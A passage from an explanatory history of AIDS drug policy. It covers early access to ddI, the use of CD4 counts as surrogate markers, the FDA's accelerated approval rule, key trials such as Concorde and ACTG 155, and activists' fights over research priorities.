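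Costs also limited who could take part. In the first large programme, the company gave the drug away, but patients or their insurers had to pay for doctors' visits and blood tests, which trials provided free. According to the National Academies, this virtually excluded poor people. They had the same right as anyone else to take a risk on the drug, but could make little use of that right without a doctor to supervise their treatment.

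### The early release of ddI

The parallel track was first tested, before its rules existed, with didanosine (ddI), a drug that acts against HIV in much the same way as AZT. Researchers presented promising early results at the Montreal conference in June 1989, and people began to think of ddI as AZT "without tears", meaning without the severe side effects. That month ACT UP/New York started talks with the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, and the FDA. The company promised to release ddI before it had finished testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Drug OK Expected Before Test Completion*, this pleased activists but irritated regulators, since only the FDA could authorise a release.

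Later in June, Fauci endorsed the parallel track in a speech in San Francisco and then named ddI as a likely first candidate. He had not warned the FDA, most of the researchers in the ACTG or his superior. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, was competing with Fauci for the activists' goodwill and responded by pushing his staff to move faster.

Bristol-Myers and the FDA wanted a narrow release, while the activists wanted ddI for anyone willing to take an informed risk. In late July all the parties met in New York with community doctors who treated AIDS patients. They agreed that people with "no other options" should get the drug, and spent the rest of the summer deciding what the phrase meant. Some of the activists were negotiating about a drug they might need themselves, and one wondered whether officials were changing a rule because the change was right or because it met his own medical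 needs.

Bristol-Myers had good commercial reasons to cooperate. It would introduce ddI to most of the country's AIDS doctors before approval, which the law normally forbade, and it earned goodwill at the FDA. Levi found no sign that anyone in the talks had asked what the drug would cost once it was on sale.

There were already signs that ddI could be toxic. In one phase 1 trial of 37 patients, eight developed nerve damage and six developed pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that can be fatal. Safety worries delayed the drug's release for several weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*. The government announced the release on 28 September 1989. Pink Sheet described how doctors could get the drug. A doctor called a free telephone number and first had to refer the patient to any trial in the area. If the patient was ineligible,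 Bristol-Myers sent a 30-day supply, and it sent more only after the doctor returned a monthly form on the patient's progress and side effects.

ddI reached patients through three trials and two access programmes. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS' "DEAR DOCTOR" LETTER WILL WARN OF DDI-ASSOCIATED PANCREATITIS* gave the enrolment on 2 March 1990:

| Route to ddI | Who could enter | Target | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
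| Trial 116, ddI against AZT | People with up to a year on AZT | 1,500 | 342 |
| Trial 117, ddI against AZT | People with at least a year on AZT | 750 | about 162 |
| Trial 118, three doses of ddI | People who could not tolerate AZT | 360 | 205 |
| Treatment IND | People who could not tolerate AZT or join a trial | none | 6,311 |
| Open safety programme | People who had worsened on AZT and could not join a trial | none | 1,234 |

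(The newsletter printed 362 for trial 117, but it also gave the figure as 22 percent of the target, and only 162 fits the totals.)

### What happened to the ddI trials

In March 1990, about 400 new patients a week were entering the access programmes and about 45 were entering the trials. By June trial enrolment had fallen to 11 a week. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher, blamed early access and said it had probably delayed the approval of both ddI and ddC. One ddC trial had enrolled three of the 300 people it needed.

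Daniel Hoth of NIAID was not persuaded. In Pink Sheet's report, he said the ddI trials had enrolled people in their first six months as quickly as any earlier AIDS trials. He thought more patients now wanted AZT because doctors had found a lower dose that was easier to tolerate. Fauci pointed out that the access programmes had started several weeks before the trials, which did not yet have the drug. He called this "a head start" and the opposite of a parallel track.

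Pink Sheet's *DDI EXPANDED ACCESS PROGRAM MAY BE AFFECTING ENROLLMENT* reported another explanation from Bristol-Myers. In March the *New York Times* had revealed that 290 of the 7,545 people in the access programmes had died, or roughly 4 percent, compared with two of about 700 in the trials, or 0.3 percent. One Harvard faculty member called the death rate a disgrace. But the people in the access programmes had been much sicker to begin with, and some had been taking the drug for longer. The comparison was therefore almost useless for judging ddI, although it could easily have frightened people away from the trials.

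Bad publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers were already complaining about slow enrolment in November. Many patients seem to have been avoiding trials that might assign them to AZT. Trial 118, which gave everyone ddI, had reached 57 percent of its enrolment target by March, even though its patients were the group with the largest access programme. Trials 116 and 117, which assigned some people to AZT, had reached less than a quarter of theirs. Early access probably made it easier to refuse AZT, particularly for people who had already spent a year on it. But trial 118 was by far the smallest, so this evidence is only suggestive.

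The trials eventually filled most of their places. By October 1991, when the FDA approved ddI on laboratory measures, they had more than 2,300 patients but no final results. Early access may have delayed the trials by months, but nobody knows how many, because the government had not set up an independent evaluation of the programme.

### Harrington's estimate

Looking back in 1996, Harrington called early access to ddI a "giant experiment" on 16,000 people. He argued that a much larger version of trial 117 would have made the parallel track unnecessary and shown within six months, rather than three years, that switching to ddI helped. He had been on the committee that designed the parallel track, so he was criticising his own work. He was also defending TAG's campaign for larger trials at the time, which gave him a reason to judge early access harshly.

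His figure for the number of patients is, if anything, too low. The drug's official label referred to more than 20,000, according to Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS SQUIBB'S VIDEX APPROVAL*. But six months looks optimistic. Suppose that within six months, 20 percent of people who stayed on AZT and 15 percent of those who switched to ddI would fall seriously ill or die. By the formula used earlier for trial size, researchers would need about 900 people in each group, or 1,800 altogether. The ddI trials together were enrolling 45 people a week, so enrolment would take 40 weeks and the result would come after about 15 months. To finish in about seven months, the trial would have had to enrol 400 people a week, as the access programmes did.

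Most of the people in those programmes could not have joined the trial. In March 1990 five out of six were there because they could not tolerate AZT, so no researcher could have randomly assigned them to take it. The others had worsened on AZT, and the trial would have required some of them to keep taking it for comparison. A larger trial with looser entry rules would probably still have given an answer well before 1992. But people who could not take AZT would have needed a parallel track anyway, unless they had been willing to go without treatment while they waited.

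Harrington also gave the programme too little credit for its evidence on safety. Of 7,806 patients whose records the FDA examined, 27 had died of pancreatitis, or about one in 290. In a trial with 900 people on ddI, researchers would have expected about three such deaths, too few to estimate the risk well. But the monthly forms could not show whether ddI prolonged life, because the programme had no comparison group.

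Bristol-Myers partly corrected this with its next drug, d4T. Its parallel track enrolled 27,000 people and compared two doses, and the lower one proved safer. Everyone in a dose comparison gets the drug, so the same design would also have been possible for the thousands of people on ddI who could not take AZT. Even with 27,000 patients, the programme could not show whether d4T was better than AZT, and by Harrington's account the separate trial meant to settle this was too small. The makers of the first protease inhibitors gave early access to only about a thousand patients each, because they needed most of their limited supply for the larger trials that TAG had demanded.

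## Surrogate markers and accelerated approval

Early access to an unapproved drug lasted only as long as the manufacturer was willing to give it away. Epstein records that John James of *AIDS Treatment News* doubted that many companies were rich and public-spirited enough to do this for years. James and other San Francisco activists wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, so that companies could sell them and insurers would pay. He blamed the delay on "dinosaur trials", in which researchers waited for enough participants to die or fall ill. The activists proposed that the FDA judge AIDS drugs by a surrogate marker instead. The agency already approved some heart drugs because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, and the obvious equivalent in AIDS was the CD4 count.

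### What a marker has to predict

Everyone agreed that people with low CD4 counts were more likely to fall ill. Susan Ellenberg, the NIAID statistician, pointed out that this made the count a good prognostic marker but not necessarily a good surrogate. A marker is a valid surrogate for a clinical endpoint only if a drug's effect on the marker predicts the drug's effect on that endpoint.

CD4 counts can predict who will fall ill without showing whether a drug that raises them prevents illness. Suppose 200 people have HIV, half with CD4 counts above 300 and half below. Over three years, 10 percent of those with high counts and 30 percent of those with low counts fall ill. Now suppose all 200 take a drug that lifts 50 of the low counts above 300. If the new cells work, those 50 people now have the lower risk. But if the drug only moves poorly working cells into the blood, they are in as much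 danger as before.

| | Ill, with a count above 300 | Ill, with a count below 300 | Ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 |
| Drug raises counts and protects | 15 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 30 |
| Drug only raises counts | 25 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 40 |

The useless drug raises CD4 counts in as many patients as the good one. Among patients taking the useless drug, those with high counts still do better than those with low counts, so a study of only these patients would show the expected link between CD4 counts and illness. To find out that the drug is useless, researchers have to compare how often treated and untreated people become ill.

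A drug can also improve the marker but do harm in another way. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming gave the example of encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors had expected this to prevent deaths, but a trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs*.

The FDA's outside advisers on antiviral drugs met in February 1991 to consider whether CD4 counts were a good enough surrogate. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalysed the 1986 AZT trial. Patients whose counts rose on AZT had done better than those whose counts did not, but the useless drug in the table would produce much the same pattern, so this was weak support for the marker. Tsiatis also found that AZT had helped patients more than the rise in their counts could explain. The CD4 count therefore failed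 the strictest definition of a surrogate, which requires the marker to account for the drug's whole effect.

Martin Delaney of Project Inform thought it was enough for the CD4 count to predict a significant part of a drug's benefit. This was reasonable, because a marker that understates the benefit would only make the FDA too cautious. A greater worry was that the count would rise in patients taking drugs that did not help them, and data from one successful drug could not show how often that would happen.

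Delaney also told the committee that trials with survival as the endpoint were becoming impossible, because patients would not stay in them for two or three years while newer drugs appeared. Epstein noted that Project Inform's own newsletter and meetings helped make patients restless. The committee unanimously endorsed CD4 counts for judging drugs that worked like AZT. Ellen Cooper, who had recently resigned from her post at the FDA, warned Delaney afterwards that activists could do themselves "more harm than good".

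### The approvals of ddI and ddC

The committee first used the new standard in July 1991, for ddI. In a trial that was still running, researchers had randomly assigned people who had taken AZT for at least a year to stay on it or switch to ddI. According to Harrington, after eight weeks CD4 counts had risen by about 15 cells per cubic millimetre in those who switched and had kept falling in those who stayed on AZT. The committee voted five to two for approval, and the FDA approved the drug that October. The British government refused to license ddI on this kind of evidence.

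Several members said they were making a policy decision, not a scientific one. Donald Abrams said his yes vote represented doctors and patients in San Francisco. Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School voted no, partly because she thought patients would have little reason to stay in the trial once their doctors could prescribe the drug. But the trial finished, and in 1992 its results confirmed that switching to ddI helped patients modestly. FDA commissioner David Kessler concluded that the agency had taken a risk and been right.

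The case for ddC was much weaker. It rested largely on ACTG 106, in which Margaret Fischl and Douglas Richman had given 56 very ill patients AZT and ddC together, in six dose combinations. The patients on higher doses gained about 120 CD4 cells on average, more than anyone had seen at that stage of the disease. But the researchers had designed the trial to test doses and side effects, so it had no control group, and only about nine patients received each combination. Burroughs Wellcome contributed another study with similar CD4 results. By Harrington's account, the only solid clinical evidence was discouraging, since twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT alone.

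In April 1992 the committee refused to recommend ddC by itself but voted eight to three for using it with AZT. Cotton again voted no. She feared that doctors would end up with many drugs and no way of telling which ones worked. The FDA approved the combination on 22 June.

A week before the ddC meeting, Kessler had announced the rule that made this kind of approval official, and the FDA finalized it that December. Under accelerated approval, a company could sell a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease if the drug improved a surrogate marker that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial failed. Activists had proposed calling this "conditional approval," and Kessler thought of it that way, but he avoided the name because insurers might have refused to pay for the drugs.

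People who agreed on little else supported the policy. It appealed to San Francisco activists and to Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, which wanted fewer regulations on industry. New York activists were more doubtful. David Barr worried that a badly designed policy would make it harder to collect data.

Their doubts were mostly about what would happen after approval. A company already selling a drug has less reason to finish its trial, because it stands to lose if the trial shows that the drug doesn't work. Kessler promised that if the evidence did not hold up, the FDA would "put the genie back in the bottle". But with only three HIV drugs on the market, it was hard to believe that officials would take one away from patients.

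### Concorde

Concorde, the trial that did most to discredit the CD4 count, began before any of these approvals. It tested AZT in people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. American researchers had stopped a similar trial, ACTG 019, in 1989 because AZT delayed the onset of AIDS. The Concorde researchers thought the American trial had been too short to show whether the delay would persist, so they continued theirs.

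By October 1991 they had randomly assigned 1,749 people either to take AZT immediately or to take a placebo and defer AZT until they became ill. After the American results, they also let doctors start AZT in the deferred group if a patient's CD4 count stayed below 500. They followed the participants for a median of 3.3 years. *Concorde* (1994), by the trial's coordinating committee, gives these results:

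| | Immediate AZT | Deferred AZT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 877 | 872 |
| Median change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| Deaths by the end of 1992 | 96 | 76 |

The difference in CD4 count between the groups, about 30 cells, lasted at least three years and was very unlikely to be due to chance. If the CD4 count had been a valid surrogate for AZT's long-term effect, people who took the drug early should have developed AIDS less often or lived longer, but they did not.

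The larger number of deaths in the immediate group does not show that early AZT killed people. The difference could be due to chance, and 15 of the deaths in that group, against 7 in the other, had causes such as overdoses, accidents and tumours that probably had nothing to do with HIV or AZT. But any benefit from early AZT must have been small, because the researchers calculated that they were unlikely to have missed a 22 percent reduction in AIDS or death.

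The researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data if they had relied on CD4 counts. When they counted a fall below 350 CD4 cells as an endpoint alongside illness and death, early AZT looked clearly better. They warned that a trial judged on CD4 counts might have stopped early with a "false-positive result". The data hinted at a real benefit in the first year, mostly a delay in milder illnesses, but it then disappeared. That early benefit agrees with what American researchers had seen in ACTG 019 before they stopped the trial.

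Burroughs Wellcome and many American researchers objected that the two groups had become too similar, since 418 people in the deferred group took AZT at some point. Such overlap can hide a drug's effect, as it does when patients evade a trial's rules. But *Concorde* reports that before becoming ill, people in the immediate group spent 81 percent of their time on AZT, compared with 16 percent in the deferred group. Most people in the deferred group who started AZT before becoming ill had low CD4 counts at the time. A large and lasting benefit would probably still have been visible despite this overlap.

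John James argued that researchers should check whether the individual patients whose counts rose on AZT did better. Those patients may well have done better, but as with Tsiatis's analysis, that would not have shown that AZT was the reason.

The Concorde researchers still considered the CD4 count an excellent guide to a patient's prognosis. They offered two explanations for its failure as a surrogate. AZT might push poorly working CD4 cells into the blood, or 30 extra cells might be too few to matter. If the second is right, a stronger drug could raise counts by more and also help patients, so Concorde did not rule out using the marker to test future drugs. Concorde also did not show that early treatment was a bad idea in general, although its result made many doctors and activists reluctant to recommend early treatment for years. In 2013, with far better drugs available, US guidelines stopped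 using the CD4 count to decide when to begin treatment, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*.

### ACTG 155

The Concorde team published a short preliminary report in April 1993. Two months later, at the international AIDS conference in Berlin, Fischl presented ACTG 155, the trial that was supposed to confirm the benefit of ddC. Researchers had randomly assigned patients who had already been taking AZT to AZT, ddC or both. The combination again raised CD4 counts the most. But 42 percent of patients on AZT, 43 percent on ddC and 39 percent on the combination had become seriously ill or died, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

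Fischl instead emphasised that the combination seemed to help patients who had started with 150 to 300 CD4 cells. NIAID issued a press release making the same point, then pulled it from the conference's media centre and replaced it with one giving the overall result. Barr shouted at Fischl from the floor that she had staked her career on these drugs and he had staked his life. In an article that Harrington quotes, Barr recalled that he and his colleagues then walked out.

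Activists accused Fischl of searching the data for a subgroup that would rescue the trial. According to the published report, the trial's leaders had chosen the subgroups in June 1992, before anyone reviewed the main results, so the accusation was partly unfair. But the researchers had not randomised patients within these subgroups, and Harrington pointed out that the subgroup that appeared to benefit had the fewest illnesses and deaths, which made its result the least reliable.

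The researchers also published an analysis that excluded data from patients more than two months after they stopped taking their drugs. In this analysis, the combination did slow the disease. Martin Hirsch, one of the investigators, thought it was at least as useful to doctors, who want to know what a drug does while someone is taking it. But people often stop taking a drug because they are getting worse, so leaving them out can make a treatment look better than it is. The researchers acknowledged this bias in their report.

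A more promising explanation for the failure was that many participants had taken AZT for months or years and probably had virus that resisted it, so for them the trial tested ddC added to a drug that had stopped working. Results from another trial, ACTG 175, supported this in 1995. Among people whose virus was not yet resistant, AZT with ddI was clearly better than AZT alone, although ddI alone was also better than AZT. Researchers had revised ACTG 175 after Concorde to make clinical endpoints a primary objective, according to Treatment Action Group's *Controversial Nucleoside Study Awakens To A World Strangely Disaffected*.

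ACTG 155 therefore showed that the CD4 rise behind ddC's approval had not led to a measurable benefit in patients like these, not that combinations were a mistake. Harrington complained that Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. According to Treatment Action Group's *Accelerated Approval Guidelines Expedite Bristol’s Launch of New Nucleoside*, by 1994 there was a recommendation to revoke the combination's approval, but ddC stayed on the market.

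### d4T

In May 1994 the FDA's advisers considered Bristol-Myers Squibb's drug d4T. The company had enrolled 359 people who had taken AZT for at least six months, and compared switching to d4T with continuing AZT. CD4 counts rose by 20 to 25 cells on d4T but returned to their starting level by week 24. On AZT they fell by up to 50 cells. d4T had no significant effect on the viral protein p24, a rough measure of the amount of virus in the blood.

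In the company's parallel track programme, more than 20 percent of patients on the higher dose and 15 percent on the lower one developed nerve damage, but the two groups otherwise did equally well. Treatment Action Group observed that their similar results could mean either that the lower dose was just as effective or that neither dose did much.

Gregg Gonsalves, the community representative on the committee, felt unable to vote for approval. In Harrington's account of the meeting, Cotton, by then the chair, asked an FDA official, David Feigal, whether evidence was required. Feigal said no. She asked whether evidence was allowed, and he said yes. This story comes from critics of the decision. Treatment Action Group's *FDA Regulation of Anti-HIV Drugs* makes their more serious complaint, that the committee now accepted one randomised trial with a better marker even when other data conflicted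 with it.

The committee recommended approval, and d4T went on sale. As Gonsalves had predicted, the confirmatory trial was too small to show whether the drug worked better than AZT, but the FDA still gave d4T full approval at the end of 1995.

### The fight over saquinavir

Roche was meanwhile preparing to apply for accelerated approval of saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor. These drugs block a different viral enzyme than AZT and its relatives do. In ACTG 229, researchers had randomly assigned 302 people to AZT with ddC, AZT with saquinavir, or all three. The three-drug group had the best CD4 counts and virus levels, but the improvements were modest. Fewer than a thousand people had taken saquinavir, for less than a year.

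On 16 June 1994, TAG, Gay Men's Health Crisis and two other AIDS organisations wrote to Kessler and asked him not to invite Roche's application for saquinavir yet. They argued that approving the drug on so little evidence would set a low standard for every later protease inhibitor, and that no other company would bother to find out whether its drug kept people alive if Roche did not have to.

At a meeting with Kessler and his staff on 11 July, they presented a review by Fleming of 16 randomised trials of AZT and similar drugs. A rise in CD4 counts was accompanied by longer survival in only two of them, and TAG concluded that the marker was no better than a coin toss. That conclusion was somewhat unfair, because many of the trials were too small or short to detect a difference in survival, and this may explain some of the marker's apparent failures. Even so, the trials gave the FDA little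 reason to trust the marker.

TAG's other proposals, as recorded in Treatment Action Group's notes of the meeting, were mostly about enforcement:

- Companies that wanted accelerated approval would present their whole research plan to the FDA's advisers before phase 2.
- Labels would warn that researchers had not yet confirmed the drug's benefit.
- The FDA would fine companies that failed to do the promised trials. Kessler questioned whether he had the power to do this.

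Feigal said that Bristol-Myers had promised to withdraw d4T if its trial did not prove a benefit. The activists asked what would happen if the trial was inconclusive, and added that they did not want the drug withdrawn. Their candor exposed a weakness in the rule, since even its critics did not want the FDA to use the main penalty.

TAG had not consulted most other activists before it approached the FDA. Roche obtained the letter and faxed it to scores of activist organisations. In August *Barron's* ran an article on the dispute headlined "Do We Have Too Many Drugs for AIDS?" with a picture of TAG's Spencer Cox, who had not said there were too many. Harrington remembers that for a few weeks Cox was the most hated AIDS activist in America. Project Inform circulated a statement defending accelerated approval, and groups around the country signed it.

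More than forty groups spoke at an FDA hearing in September. Activists from the Midwest and South objected that activists on the coasts did not speak for them on access to drugs. TAG argued that easy approval encouraged companies to make more drugs like AZT instead of looking for better ones. Its opponents answered that small companies could not afford long trials and would stay out of AIDS research without accelerated approval. Both effects are plausible, and neither side had much evidence on which was larger.

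The groups also disagreed about whom they represented. Harrington thought many activists at these hearings were unusual patients, with good doctors, the latest information and a strong wish to try everything. Most people with HIV had none of these advantages and needed to know whether an expensive, toxic drug was worth taking. His opponents could reply that nobody had to take a drug because it was on sale, and that people with no time left needed the choice now. But this choice also affected later patients, because a trial with an untreated comparison group would be very hard to run if saquinavir became standard treatment before anyone had tested it properly.

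The dispute eased once TAG made clear that it wanted to enforce accelerated approval, not abolish it. Kessler kept the policy and promised companies clearer guidelines. The FDA granted saquinavir accelerated approval at the end of 1995, about eighteen months after the letter.

It is hard to say whether patients lost anything by waiting. A later trial showed that saquinavir, taken with another drug, prolonged survival in people with advanced disease, so some people who died in 1995 might have lived longer with it. But the dose was far too low, and Harrington writes that this could leave patients with virus resistant to the better protease inhibitors that were about to arrive. In June 1994, nobody knew enough to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of resistance.

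### Ritonavir, indinavir and TAG's claim of credit

TAG also pressed the manufacturers directly. Roche expanded one of its saquinavir trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, using a design that Cox had proposed. Patients with advanced AIDS could take whichever of the older drugs they and their doctors preferred, and were randomly assigned to add either ritonavir or a placebo. Nobody had to give up a treatment to enter, which removed a common reason for refusing to join a trial. Abbott also agreed to count illnesses and deaths.

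In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months. The FDA quickly gave it full approval. Harrington called the trial the clearest evidence for an HIV drug since the AZT trial ten years earlier, and credited TAG's control group and insistence on clinical endpoints.

His claim about the design is believable, even though it comes from TAG, because a TAG report described and praised Abbott's unusual control group in February 1995, a year before anyone knew the result. It is harder to credit TAG with how clear the result was, because ritonavir was a much stronger drug. By Harrington's figures, ddC reduced the amount of virus in the blood by half a log, or about two-thirds, while ritonavir reduced it by two logs, or 99 percent, within two weeks. Researchers can detect a strong drug's effect in a much smaller trial, and TAG had demanded very large trials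 because it expected more weak drugs.

Merck was the company least receptive to TAG's ideas. Within weeks of ritonavir's approval, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Merck's drug, indinavir, on surrogate markers alone. The clinical trial that TAG wanted, ACTG 320, went ahead largely with public money and was designed to enrol 2,000 patients. It compared two older drugs with the same two plus indinavir, and ended ahead of schedule in 1997 because adding indinavir had roughly halved the rate of AIDS and death.

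This history gives some support to both Merck's critics and its defenders. The FDA was right to approve indinavir on markers, and more people would have died if it had waited for ACTG 320. But officials had better reason to trust the markers than they had had with ddC. New tests could measure the virus directly, and Anthony Fauci, once the most prominent backer of CD4 counts, now considered the amount of virus a fundamentally better marker. The drugs attack the virus, which destroys CD4 cells, so the amount of virus reflects their effect more directly. In the ritonavir trial, a drug that greatly reduced the virus had also kept people alive. TAG had insisted on counting deaths in that trial, which probably made it easier to approve the next drugs on markers alone.

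### The rule since 1996

Accelerated approval soon spread beyond AIDS, especially to cancer and rare diseases, and Congress wrote it into law in 2012. In cancer, the marker is often tumour shrinkage, which does not always mean patients live longer. The FDA has approved more than 300 products this way, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a policy paper in favour of the programme. By December 2021, the FDA had converted half of the accelerated approvals into ordinary ones and withdrawn 12 percent.

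The remaining 38 percent were still unresolved. Some had been on sale for only a short time, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures. The median wait for the converted drugs was 3.2 years, which the USC Schaeffer Center treats as the time patients gained. That is probably an overestimate. The same paper notes that recruiting patients is harder once a drug is on sale, which suggests that some of these trials would have finished sooner if the FDA had waited for them.

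The most disputed approval was for aducanumab (Aduhelm), a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's advisers had voted against the drug, and experts disagreed about whether clearing amyloid slowed dementia. A slide deck from the National Academies lists the decision among the main criticisms of the programme, along with late confirmatory trials and slow withdrawals. In 2022 Medicare restricted payment for all drugs in its class. The manufacturer gave up on aducanumab in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial.

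In December 2022 Congress required the FDA to set the terms of a confirmatory trial before approving a drug, and let it insist that the trial already be under way. TAG had similarly asked in 1994 that companies present their research plans before phase 2. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. In draft guidance in early 2025, the FDA said that it generally intended to require trials to be under way before approval. This gives companies much less opportunity to delay, and lets researchers recruit many of their patients before the drug is on sale. The USC Schaeffer Center warns that the requirement could also postpone some approvals, and wants the FDA to track whether this happens.

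Gonsalves, who had refused to vote for d4T, criticized today's patient groups in a 2023 article in The Nation, *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. He wrote that they cite the movement's early slogans when they ask for weaker standards, but forget that activists later demanded proof that drugs worked as well. He was especially critical of the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs without even the marker evidence that accelerated approval requires, and give them up to eight years to provide data. He pointed out that approval is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials.

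The USC Schaeffer Center defends faster access, though it was not answering Gonsalves and does not go as far as that bill. It argues that the programme has helped turn HIV into a controllable disease, and that serious concerns about procedure apply to only a small share of approvals. It suggests that when confirmatory trials are hard to run, companies could use more data from ordinary medical practice, such as patient registries and insurance claims. These records are good for finding side effects in large numbers of people. They are much weaker evidence that a drug works, because doctors choose who gets it and those patients may differ from the rest.

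Gonsalves would rather bring back large parallel track programmes, so that patients could get a drug free while its trials continued. The company would still have an incentive to finish the trials, but somebody would have to pay for the drug, and companies say they cannot afford to. Activists turned to accelerated approval partly for this reason, so a new parallel track would need public money or a law requiring companies to provide the drug free.

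## Neglected research: what activists added to the research agenda

Faster approval and the parallel track could help patients only if a drug for their illness already existed. In 1989 as many as half of people with AIDS had a widespread infection with *Mycobacterium avium*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium. Most doctors gave them three or four tuberculosis drugs at once, but this did little good, and these patients needed research on their infection.

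Activists got existing drugs to patients sooner, changed how trials were run, and changed some of the questions researchers studied. Success at one of these did not guarantee success at the others, though people often treat them as a single achievement. For example, an activist could win early access to ddI while no one was researching the infection that was killing him.

The sociologists David Hess, Scott Frickel and their colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that people outside the institutions want but that the institutions ignore, don't fund or leave incomplete. Frickel and colleagues set out the term in a 2010 article. It covers only research that somebody wants, not everything that is unknown. But the people who want the research may be wrong, and an institution may have good reasons to spend its money on something else.

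### What ACT UP asked for in 1989

ACT UP/New York complained in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* that the government had no overall plan for AIDS research. The NIH waited for scientists to propose studies, so progress came "in bits and pieces". ACT UP wanted a strategy that covered every illness HIV causes, drawn up with people who had the disease.

Only two of the document's twelve principles are mainly about what to study. They call for the overall strategy and for as much effort on opportunistic infections as on drugs against HIV. The rest deal mostly with who could join trials, how researchers ran them, what drugs cost and how soon patients could get them. ACT UP also wanted full voting members on six kinds of body, including the FDA's advisory committees, local ethics boards and a committee for the parallel track. The two with a large say in what the government studied were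 the ACTG's executive committee and the AIDS Clinical Drug Development Committee, which chose drugs for the ACTG to test.

ACT UP's most detailed demands are in its lists of drugs and conditions. It named six drugs that it wanted released at once and eight treatments that it wanted tested faster, with ddC on both lists. It also suggested research on each of the infections, cancers and other conditions that come with AIDS. Harrington, who served on the ACTG's committee for opportunistic infections, recalled which drugs for those infections the network went on to study. The table combines his account with the later history of the HIV drugs.

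| Subject raised in 1989 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Fluconazole, for fungal infections | ACTG research in the early 1990s showed that it prevented them |
| Ganciclovir, for cytomegalovirus in the eye | ACTG research in the early 1990s showed that it worked |
| Trimetrexate, for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia | ACTG research in the early 1990s showed that it worked |
| Prevention of *M. avium* infection | ACTG research in the early 1990s showed that clarithromycin worked; ACT UP had suggested other drugs |
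| ddI | The ACTG and Bristol-Myers tested it from 1989; the benefit was modest and short-lived |
| ddC | The ACTG found no measurable benefit in people who had already taken AZT |
| Drugs based on CD4, the molecule to which HIV attaches | The simplest version had failed by 1990 |
| Drugs that block HIV's protease | Companies had them in early trials by 1992, and the FDA approved the first in 1995 |
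| Treatments for severe weight loss and for damage to the brain and nerves | Activists still considered both neglected in 1992 |

Harrington had reason to remember his own committee's successes, and the table does not show that researchers did any of this because ACT UP had asked. Doctors were already using ganciclovir, ddI had been through its first trials, and drug companies had their own reasons to look for protease inhibitors.

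ACT UP was better at identifying neglected illnesses than at picking drugs. It pointed out that five infections occurred in at least 80 percent of people with AIDS, and researchers found ways to prevent or treat several of them. But it recommended hypericin, a herbal extract, largely because infected mice had lived much longer on it. It gave "top research priority" to infusions of antibody-rich plasma based on two British studies without control groups. It also said the nerve damage and pancreatitis caused by ddI were reversible, but some of the people who later took the drug died of pancreatitis. This isn't surprising, because patients and their doctors could see which illnesses were killing people, but nobody could tell from a test tube or a mouse which drug would work.

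ACT UP's advice on method was also weak in places. The group thought researchers could easily test preventive drugs without randomisation, because they can see whether someone gets an infection. But researchers also need to know how many people would have got the infection without the drug.

### Why opportunistic infections came second

By ACT UP's count, three-quarters of the people in ACTG trials in 1989 were in trials of AZT. In May of that year, Anthony Fauci said too few researchers were interested in opportunistic infections. ACT UP called this explanation "spurious" and blamed his institute's bureaucracy. Its example was diclazuril, a possible treatment for cryptosporidiosis, a parasitic infection that causes severe diarrhoea. Existing treatments did not work, and specialists wanted a trial. According to ACT UP, the committee that chose drugs met only three times a year and would not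 consider diclazuril because the researchers had sent too few copies of their proposal.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Harrington wrote that most of the ACTG's researchers had previously worked only on herpes, a virus that a single drug controls in most people. It was more natural for them to look for a similar drug against HIV than to start studying fungi and parasites.

The NIH's process for awarding grants did not correct this. Treatment Action Group explained in its 1992 review that the expert panels judged each proposal on its scientific merit and did not consider what research the country needed overall. Even if the panels judged every proposal well, an infection could go unstudied because nobody good had applied. But the ACTG's hospitals received their money through cooperative agreements, which gave the NIH more control over the work than ordinary grants did, so NIAID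 had some power to act if researchers were not interested in opportunistic infections.

Researchers also had a respectable scientific reason to put HIV first. The virus causes the immune damage that lets the other infections in, so a drug that stopped it would prevent them all. The drug combinations of 1996 eventually confirmed this. In 1989, though, AZT was still the only approved drug against HIV, while doctors already had an antibiotic, Bactrim, that prevented the most common fatal infection, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. ACT UP cited a 1977 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that Bactrim worked. More than 30,000 Americans with AIDS had since died of this pneumonia, about 17,000 of them after activists first asked Fauci for trials of a preventive drug. Prevention would not have saved all of them, since some people could not tolerate Bactrim and others did not know they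 had HIV until they fell ill. But even partial success would have mattered a great deal, and it required no new discovery about HIV.

### Women and the definition of AIDS

Researchers' neglect of women affected the definition of AIDS itself. The CDC's definition was largely a list of illnesses that doctors had seen in gay men. It left out gynaecological conditions such as cervical cancer and pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. The CDC used the definition to count cases, but the Social Security Administration also relied on it when deciding who qualified for disability benefits. A woman with HIV could be too ill to work and still not meet the government's definition of AIDS.

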